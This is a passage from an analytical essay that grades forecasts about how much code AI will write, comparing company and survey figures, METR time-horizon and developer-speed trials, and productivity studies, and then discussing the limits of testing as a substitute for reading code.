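Amodei has defended the forecast. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. Redwood Research objected more to this defence than to the forecast, because Amodei had an incentive to suggest that he had been right and that AI was progressing fast.

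The forecast itself was a modest error by the author's scoring. He took "three to six months" to mean about a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for failure. One way to compare two forecasters is to take the probability that each gave to what actually happened, divide one by the other, and express the ratio in bits:

credit = log₂(sceptic's probability ÷ Amodei's probability)

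A sceptic who gave failure a 75% chance would score log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.35), or about 1.1 bits. The author thought he would have scored a little over one bit himself, about as much as someone gets for correctly calling a single coin toss.

Anthropic has since come much closer to Amodei's number. In January 2026 a spokesperson put the company-wide share of AI-written code at 70 to 90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more careful figure of over 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders were estimating 90% or more at the time, but their estimates included scripts and experiments. The lower figure counts only lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude, and its tracing has gaps.

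By November, AI wrote more than 90% of the changes to Anthropic's core code, according to the Huxiu article. Amodei's 90% forecast therefore probably came true at his own company between 14 and 20 months after he made it. Redwood's author had expected 9 to 15 months, which was a much better forecast but may still have been slightly early.

### A growing share of a growing total

Anthropic's engineers also merge eight times as much code as they used to, which made Osmani doubt that anyone reads it all carefully. According to Anthropic, the daily amount per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

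The growing total makes AI's share harder to interpret. If AI writes *A* lines and people write *H*, AI's share is

*A* ÷ (*A* + *H*)

The share reaches 90% when *A* is nine times *H*. That can happen because people type less, or because they type as much as before and agents add nine times that amount.

An Anthropic engineer who merged 100 lines of code a day in 2024 would be merging 800 by mid-2026, and Claude would have written at least 640 of them. The other 160 or so would still exceed the engineer's whole daily output in 2024, so the 80% figure doesn't show by itself that people at Anthropic type less code than before. They probably do type much less, since the remainder includes files that other tools generated and some of Claude's code that the company failed to trace. One employee reported writing no code for about five months.

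Some of the new code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought these fixes would have taken a person four years. A forecast that AI will write 90% of code can therefore come true without AI taking over 90% of the work programmers used to do.

### Why the figures for AI's share disagree

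Outside Anthropic, published figures for AI's share run from 10% to 75%. They come from people who counted different things in different ways.

Google reports that AI generated 25% of its new code in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* adds that human developers review this code.

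Other figures come from surveys. DX published its latest figures in July, in *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026). Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) summarises a survey by JetBrains, which makes code editors.

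GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, counts the pull requests that an agent drafted, and EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) reports the figures. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) counts pull requests that name an agent as co-author in a million critical open-source repositories. Daniotti et al. (2026), in *Science*, used a classifier, a program trained to tell AI-written code from code written by people.

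| Who measured | AI's share | Period | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 | Lines merged into its own production code |
| Google | 75% | April 2026 | Its own new code |
| DX | 52.7% | April to June 2026 | Code at more than 500 companies, as developers estimate it |
| JetBrains | 47% | 2026 survey | New code |
| Sonar | 42% | 2025 | Code that AI generated or "significantly assisted", as respondents estimate it |
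| GitHub | Over 40% | September 2026 | Pull requests that began with an agent's draft |
| Daniotti et al. | 29% | End of 2024 | Python functions by US developers in open-source projects |
| AI World | 10% | May 2026 | Pull requests naming an agent as co-author |

The age of the 29% figure explains a lot. Daniotti and colleagues' data stop at the end of 2024, before coding agents were common, so the figure mostly describes a time when people accepted suggestions or copied code from a chatbot. In January 2026, when the data were already more than a year old, Nolan (2026) reported the figure in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* as the share AI "now" writes. The abstract of the Science paper also says "currently".

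It is still the most carefully measured of the eight. To train the classifier, Daniotti et al. collected functions that people had written in 2018, before capable AI models existed. One model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. Given one function by a person and one by AI, the classifier rates the AI function as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. The researchers then ran it on five million functions from 2019 to 2024. The estimated share written by AI was 23 to 24% in Germany and France and 20% in India. In the United States, it was higher among newcomers to GitHub (37%) than among the most experienced developers (27%).

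Daniotti and colleagues treat similar shares claimed by Microsoft and Amazon as some support for their estimate. The support is weak because the companies counted their own code using their own methods. Microsoft's chief executive gave his figure of about 30% in April 2025, several months after the study's data end.

The definitions also differ. Sonar's respondents included code that AI only helped write, while DX excludes AI-written code that a person substantially rewrote. GitHub's measure counts a one-line correction the same as a thousand-line feature, and includes pull requests that people later edited. AI World's measure probably misses a good deal because developers don't always credit the agent.

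DX's figures need particular care because so many people quote them. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) interprets developers' answers as the share of coding work they delegate to AI, rather than a literal share of the code. Developers may also exaggerate if they think their managers want them to use AI. DX has published several figures for the first quarter of 2026, including an early 26.9% covering 4.2 million developers, 27.4% in its quarterly report, and 34% in the July report. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the jump to 52.7% a quarter later is too large to dismiss in the same way.

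AI also tends to write longer code than people do. The median pull request at DX's companies grew from 44 lines to 72 in a year, a 64% increase that DX describes as "nearly doubled". If people needed 44 lines per job and agents needed 72, agents that did half the jobs would write 62% of the lines.

Agent-drafted pull requests on GitHub rose about sixfold between March and September, to 110 million a month, and their share of all pull requests went from 17% to over 40%. Both can be true only if other pull requests also increased, probably by half or more, so people did not start fewer changes even though agents' share grew.

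### Grading the forecasts

Nobody has measured AI's share of all the code in the world. The fairest test of a forecast about the whole industry is probably a broad sample of companies such as DX's, despite its faults. Forecasts about what developers do or what AI can do need different tests, and the table lists a proposed test for each.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Fairest test | Outcome by December 2026 |
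|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI, 2023 | There will be no programmers in five years | 2028 | Almost nobody earns a living by programming | Open, but very unlikely |
| Matt Garman, head of Amazon's cloud business, June 2024 | In 24 months "or some amount of time", most developers may not be coding | June 2026, loosely | Most developers leave nearly all the writing to AI | Missed; AI wrote about half |
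| Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, January 2025 | An AI agent will match a good mid-level engineer at coding and problem-solving | End of 2025 | An agent finishes such an engineer's usual tasks without rescue | Roughly right on coding, unproven on the rest |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Share of merged code | Wrong for the industry and for Anthropic, which got there later |
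| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | The same, at 95% or more | Didn't happen, but "may" protects him |
| Arvind Krishna, head of IBM, March 2025 | AI could write 20 to 30% of code | None | The same measure as for Amodei | Right at first, too low by mid-2026 |
| Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, spring 2025 | AI will write 95% of code in five years | 2030 | Share of merged code | Open and plausible |
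| Simon Willison, developer, January 2026 | It will be undeniable that AI writes good code | January 2027 | Experienced developers accept AI's code as readily as a colleague's | Right in substance |
| Willison, January 2026 | Typing code by hand will go the way of punch cards | January 2032 | Nobody is paid just to type code | Open and plausible |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may do most or all software engineering from start to finish | July 2026 to January 2027 | Agents deliver and maintain products with little help from engineers | Open |
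| Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code, February 2026 | The job title "software engineer" could be gone | End of 2026 | Companies stop using it | Open for four more weeks; the title is still common |

Garman's forecast missed, but it came fairly close. When his 24 months ran out, the median company in DX's sample said that AI wrote about half its code, and many developers had stopped writing any themselves. "Most developers" and "not coding" still overstated the change. He had also allowed for "some amount of time", so he could say he was early rather than wrong.

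How accurate Zuckerberg's forecast was depends on what a mid-level engineer's job requires. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) writes that after Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in November and December 2025, the share of his code that he wrote by hand fell below 10%. He says the same of many other expert programmers he knows. But he also thinks that building software with agents still takes "enormous skill, experience and depth of understanding". Companies expect their mid-level engineers to have some of these qualities.

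Willison dates his forecasts more clearly than most, at one, three and six years. He thinks the claim that AI writes garbage code was correct in 2023, mostly correct through 2024, and no longer correct in 2025. Anthropic's experience roughly fits this timeline. Many of its staff believe that Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though not all agree. Willison's forecast that it would become "undeniable" that AI writes good code went too far as a prediction about opinion, since Loker still wrote in May that AI tools are much worse than people at producing correct code.

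Willison also forecast that within a year developers would finally solve sandboxing (running unfamiliar code where it can't damage or steal anything) and that careless use of coding agents would cause a security disaster. He admits that every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing attack, and that it hasn't happened yet.

He expects that by January 2029 somebody will have built a complete web browser mainly with AI, and that nobody will be surprised. That forecast looks cautious, since Anthropic's agents wrote a prototype operating system in November. He also expects to know by then whether cheaper code has raised the demand for software engineers or cut their pay.

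Amodei made his forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, and the period it covers ends in about a month. Some evidence from Anthropic supports it. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged the results. Anthropic also reports that Claude still lags well behind people at choosing goals and that human review has become a bottleneck. Choosing goals and review are both part of engineering from start to finish. In the wider industry, where AI was writing about half the code at mid-year, the forecast will almost certainly fail if it meant all of the work, and will probably fail if it meant most of it.

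In January, Cherny expected most of the industry to reach figures like his own 100% "in the coming months", though he said some companies would take longer. His forecast about job titles, which Munis (2026) reported in Fortune, has a clear deadline. That forecast is still open, as is his forecast that developers will give up code editors.

### Sceptics whom AI overtook

Krishna made his forecast at the South by Southwest festival in the same week as Amodei's. He said AI would write "more like 20-30%" of code, not 90%, because it suited simple uses of code and there were just as many complicated ones. He set no deadline. If he was talking about the same six months as Amodei, he was right about the industry by a wide margin. But his reason had nothing to do with timing, so he seems to have meant a lasting limit. The 30% limit held for about a year. Google was already close to it when he spoke,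 with AI producing more than 25% of the company's new code.

A fair comparison judges both forecasts on the same terms. Krishna's is much more accurate if the deadline is September 2025. By December 2026, however, Amodei's 90% is closer to the figure at Anthropic than Krishna's 30% is to the figure at almost any large software company that publishes one.

People who reported measurements made a similar mistake by treating the latest number as stable. DX offered its 22% for late 2025 as a "reality check against vendor marketing claims", which was fair at the time. Early in 2026 it headlined its next result *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*. One quarter later the figure was over 50%. DX attributes the jump to newer models, company mandates, practice, and tools that fit better into developers' work.

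The Information's headline that Amodei's prediction "hasn't panned out" was correct in September 2025, but it was little guide to the following year. The F grade that Claude gave the prediction was also correct at the time. A forecast that misses its date can still come true soon afterwards, but sceptics often wrote as if a missed date meant it never would.

### How the forecasters went wrong

Most forecasts of rapid change whose dates have passed predicted it too soon. The delays have been much shorter than Simon's, and Amodei was off by only about a year at his own company. One well-documented case isn't enough to justify multiplying the timeline in every AI company's forecast by three or four, and nobody yet knows how late the industry as a whole will be in reaching 90%.

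Nearly all the optimists had a commercial interest in AI. Amodei and Cherny sell a coding agent, Scott's employer owns GitHub and its coding assistant, and Garman's company rents out the computers that AI runs on. This doesn't make them wrong, and they also see new models before anyone else does. Commercial interest doesn't explain everything either, since Krishna's IBM also sells AI. But it does seem to affect offhand remarks. In January 2026 Cherny put AI's share of code across the rest of Anthropic at "pretty much 100%", while the company's spokesperson gave 70 to 90%. Amodei similarly narrowed his "absolutely true" claim when Benioff asked about it. When Anthropic has published figures with a definition, they have been lower and more believable, and Redwood Research asked for more of them.

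Most of the forecasts are very hard to refute because they use vague wording such as "may", "could" and "some amount of time", or "coding", which can mean typing or the whole job. Amodei's March 2025 forecast was one of the better ones because it gave a number and a date, so critics could show that it failed. Redwood's author worried that criticising it would discourage other company heads from making predictions that anyone can check. Few forecasters grade themselves, but Willison (2026) looked back at his forecasts of January 2025 and wrote, "With hindsight I did very badly".

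Like the older forecasts, almost all of these are about who writes code, not who reads it. Amodei assumed in 2025 that programmers would still judge whether a design was secure. Google's engineers have to approve the 75% that AI generates. Anthropic expects its staff to stop writing code and "shift to only reviewing it" once AI's code is as good as people's. Cherny's forecast about code editors comes closer to being about reading, because most developers also read code in an editor, but a developer without one could still read each change on GitHub before merging it.

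Only a few people, such as Jain and Loker, have predicted when humans will stop reading code, and figures for how much code AI writes can't show whether they are right. When a company reports that AI wrote 75% of its code, a person may have studied every line or just clicked a button to approve it.

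## Forecasts of ability and productivity compared with measurements

Survey organisers, unlike most company heads, usually make clear how to judge a forecast, because they ask many people for a number by a certain date and then publish the result. Most of their software forecasts are about how well AI will do on coding tests or how much faster it will make developers. People often treat both as evidence about whether anyone will need to understand code, which is a different question.

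### Benchmark scores

SWE-bench counts a reported problem as solved if the AI's fix passes the project's own tests. Monperrus traces the rise in scores from about 1.7% for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12.5% with SWE-agent, a system that gave the model better ways to search and edit files, and then to over 50% by late 2024. Some of the rise comes from a cleaner test, because the early scores are for the full benchmark and the later ones are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked for mistakes. But scores on Verified alone have since passed 80%.

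Around the start of 2025, AI Digest surveyed 421 people, who forecast the best scores on five benchmarks for the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group, later analysed their answers. On SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's o3 model had just reached 72%, the median forecast was 88% and the best actual score was 80.9%. The forecasts were almost exactly right for a set of very hard maths problems. They were too low for tests of computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and hacking skills (62% forecast, 82% actual).

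These people were not typical. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Smaller groups of enthusiasts were further off on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. Ten forecasters from a Harvard student group expected about 94% in *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus. In Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), the estimate from 15 forecasters was 7 January 2026.

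A broader panel made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed.

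The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks came from a test with only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and each of the previous leaders had solved one. The experts' forecasts were still much too low, as the institute had found with earlier tests of maths and general knowledge. Knowing the field doesn't seem to improve forecasts much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 forecasts from 2022 on AI and other risks, and found that specialists and superforecasters did about equally well.

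### What METR's time horizon measures

A benchmark stops being useful for forecasting once AI solves nearly all of it. Many forecasters therefore prefer METR's time horizon, which can keep rising as long as METR can find harder tasks. METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is

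chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

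Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of that year. Extending the long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year gave a little under 20 hours, but she added a few hours because recent growth looked faster. The jump from five hours to twelve came within weeks of her forecast, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview later reportedly reached at least 16, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

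The panel was similarly surprised that spring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

Forecasters have also expected too much. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen fairly good reasons to expect very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by then. Instead, the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, which was faster than before but without any very large jump. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the models of late 2025 and early 2026 then twice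 exceeded its author's expectations.

| Forecast | Value expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Harvard group: the same | 94% | 80.9% |
| Expert panel: LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Cotra: 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours by early March, reportedly 16 or more by May |
| Expert panel: 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |

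The horizon is also a rough measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

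*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newest results, from November. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on work that can be checked continued at an exponential rate, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models did worse where success takes judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of them useful.

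Anyone who plans to use code without reading it needs an agent that is right far more often than half the time. If Mythos Preview's horizon is 16 hours at 50% and about three hours at 80%, a curve through those two points puts its 99% horizon at around four minutes. This is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons and would need many more short tasks to measure them. Tests or a second agent would catch some of the failures. But even if a forecast that agents will soon do a week's work at 50% reliability proves right, they could still make mistakes in much shorter jobs.

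### The date of a "superhuman coder"

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters used two methods to estimate when one would arrive. One extended METR's trend, and the other estimated when AI would master a benchmark of research engineering and how long it would then take to progress to real work.

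The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with events and estimated progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The forecasters had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on their published graph, which contained an error.

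By early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Full automation of coding is a slightly easier milestone than a superhuman coder, so these dates amount to a delay of at least two years. Later in 2026, the group raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90% and moved its dates slightly earlier.

One of the model's predictions can be checked this month. In a typical run at the scenario's speed, the 80% horizon reaches about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. METR's figure in May was three hours, so reaching 120 would require more than five doublings in under eight months. Even if a system met the definition of a superhuman coder, the company using it might still need people who understood the code.

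### METR's trials of developers' speed

Benchmarks test AI tools without the people who use them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI, so easier tasks shouldn't have ended up mostly in one group.

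Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists whom METR consulted predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

This was a sound trial of early-2025 tools on projects that the developers already understood, but it provides little evidence about the agents of December 2026. Its finding about self-reports has dated less. The developers got the direction of the effect wrong beforehand, and they still got it wrong after doing some of the work with AI and some without.

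In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% or so for the ten returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by an estimated 4% for the other 47 (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR thinks both estimates probably understate the gain.

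Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a problem for METR's study. Between 30 and 50% said they had held back tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to put up with working without AI. Those who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

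*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates speed-ups of 5 to 25%, depending on how it adjusts for the missing tasks and people. METR is now considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that everyone does, and trials in which each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. It has also turned to surveys, though it warns that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities (METR, 2026), and the first trial gives strong reason to take that warning seriously.

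Developers who turn down paid work because they would have to do it without AI clearly value the tools, though they may value them for saving effort as much as time.

### From more code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined a different outcome, how much developers produce. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools, for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI privately.

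The main measure was commits, which are saved bundles of related changes. A pull request may contain several. After about half a year with autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, developers made roughly 40% more commits. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The gain shrank at each later stage of the work.

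| What developers produced each week | After adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects they contributed to | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, while adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a 23% rise in commits. Even if busy periods explained that whole rise, the gains from agents would remain large.

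The 30% increase in releases is less certain than the 180% increase in commits. It is the sum of about 10% from autocomplete and about 20% from agents that work alongside people. It includes nothing for agents that work alone, because the researchers couldn't isolate their contribution. It also covers only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before adopting the tool, so it excludes anyone whom AI helped to release a first program. Commits may have increased less than lines of code partly because AI writes longer code. The gains were still growing when the study ended. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the increase in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

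Demirer and colleagues blame the human work that remains, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI supplies at one stage and human effort at the next. At zero, extra code would be worth nothing without extra human effort to match. In the standard economic model, if people's effort stays the same and code becomes free and unlimited, output can grow at most by a factor of

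(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*))

where *s* is the share of the cost that went on writing code and *σ* is the elasticity, which must be below 1. If writing code was half the cost, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a limit of about 1.26. Unlimited free code would then raise output at the next stage by only 26%, unless people also changed how they did their part.

People may also not use the software that gets finished. The number of new apps released has increased since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which can be very valuable with only a few users.

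Thomas Kwa of METR is more optimistic about engineers at AI companies. Kwa (2026) calculates from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' total output there. He assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before, which is doubtful because the number of lines grew much faster than the number of commits in Demirer and colleagues' data. He notes that others at METR disagree with him.

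### A day's work on Codex

Epoch AI tried to measure the same kind of gain at OpenAI, using the public code of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each of 7,524 merged pull requests. It then added up the estimated hours for each day one of 41 core contributors worked.

In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of those days contained work that would take more than 24 hours unaided. A year earlier the figure was 2%, but that was two days out of 101, and it fell to 0.7% the following quarter. The rise since the end of 2025 is much better evidence, with the share of days containing at least 12 hours' worth going from 7% to 25%.

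Epoch AI treats the hours as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or chosen simpler designs, and would not have spent 30 hours on some of these changes. The three models' estimates put the changes in nearly the same order but differed in size, with the highest typically 2.5 times the lowest. On three quarters of days, even these generous estimates came to less than 12 hours, although the company makes coding agents and has strong reasons to use them heavily.

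### What follows for forecasts about understanding

The expert panel underestimated AI's test scores. AI enthusiasts' forecasts were about right overall but too high on SWE-bench Verified, the test closest to everyday programming. A popular summary of this record is that forecasters underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its effect on finished work, but the part about test scores fits only the expert panel.

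The second half rests mainly on METR's first trial, in which every group predicted a large speed-up but the tools slowed people down. Demirer and colleagues measured releases but had no earlier forecasts of releases to compare them with. In a well-documented error in the other direction, the 421 people in the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. Revenue measures what customers will pay rather than how much work they finish, but this underestimate is hard to reconcile with a general habit of exaggerating AI's practical effects.

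The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a large gain in writing code leads to a much smaller gain in released software. If commits nearly triple, that doesn't necessarily mean the human part of the work has shrunk by as much. The same caution applies to test scores. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

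The small gain in releases doesn't prove, though, that people must keep reading code. If review is what holds releases back, a company has equally strong reasons to improve it and to drop it, and Demirer and colleagues' figures would look much the same just before either decision. The figures also don't separate the time people spend understanding a change from the time they spend deciding whether to release it, and a team could stop trying to understand changes while still deciding which ones to release.

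Checking a forecast that by 2030 nobody will understand most new code would require testing the people responsible for a sample of recently merged changes, because time horizons and commit counts don't show whether anyone understands the code. For the online shop, a tester could ask the developer who approved the discount how much a customer gets back after returning one of three £20 items, then run the program to check the answer.

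## Whether tests can stand in for reading

People who stop reading code rely on tests to find out whether it works, so a lot depends on what a passing test proves. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that puts a list of numbers in order, and tests only that no number in the result is smaller than the one before it. This program passes:

```python
def sort(items):
    return []
```

An empty list has no numbers in the wrong order, so it passes a test that checks only the order. The developer can fix the test by also requiring the result to contain the same numbers as the input, each appearing the same number of times. A program that meets both conditions for every list sorts correctly.

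A sorting program that meets both conditions could still be useless. It might try every possible arrangement of the numbers until one is in order. Ten numbers have about 3.6 million arrangements, which a fast computer gets through in well under a second. Twenty have 2.4 billion billion, which could take 77 years at a billion a second. Another program might store all the arrangements before choosing one, and run out of memory. The developer can test for speed and memory use too, but has to think of it. Someone who read either program would probably notice the problem without having thought of it beforehand.

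Tests also cover only the inputs that somebody tries. Dijkstra wrote that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he allowed an exception in the same essay for functions with a limited set of inputs, where a tester can try them all. The online shop's discount rule is such a function. If order totals are whole pence up to £1,000, there are about 100,000 of them, and a computer can check the discounted price of every one in moments. That would prove the two new lines correct for those orders, but it wouldn't reveal the refund error, which is in another part of the program.

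### How many clean runs are enough

A tester who can't try everything can run the program on a sample of real use and estimate how often it fails. If it fails on a share *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*)

This chance drops to 5% when *pn* reaches about 3. After *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *A Look at the Rule of Three* covers its origin and how well it works for small samples. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs 30,000 clean runs for 95% confidence, or 46,000 for 99% (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*).

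A shop with 1,000 orders a day would reach 30,000 in a month if nobody changed the program. Strictly speaking, each change creates a new program, so the count restarts. If agents merge a change every hour, each version handles about 40 orders. Most changes leave most of the program alone, so earlier orders are still some evidence that the current version works, but a team can judge how much only if it knows what each change affects.

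For software that lives depend on, the same rule requires an impractical amount of testing. Supporting aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without a failure. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A single copy that just met this target would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

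Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether engineers could fix bugs as they found them and extrapolate from the improvement. They used data from an experiment in which a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% between the first bug removed and the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after engineers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

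They did find one kind of system that testers could check in a reasonable time. If a program receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They doubted this would help much in practice, because slow systems usually need longer for each input and somebody still has to check the answers. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful, arguing that engineers can put a number on reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. An online shop needs far less reliability than flight control, so the statistics are far more useful to its owner than to an aircraft maker.

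### Test customers and real customers

The bound holds only if the test inputs follow the same pattern as real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two patterns be identical, not merely similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The supplier's operating records leave out maintenance, so they show a long run without failures. A customer whose equipment occasionally produces that combination will see the software fail repeatedly.

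They also describe a developer who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals in a program and assured assessors that it had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

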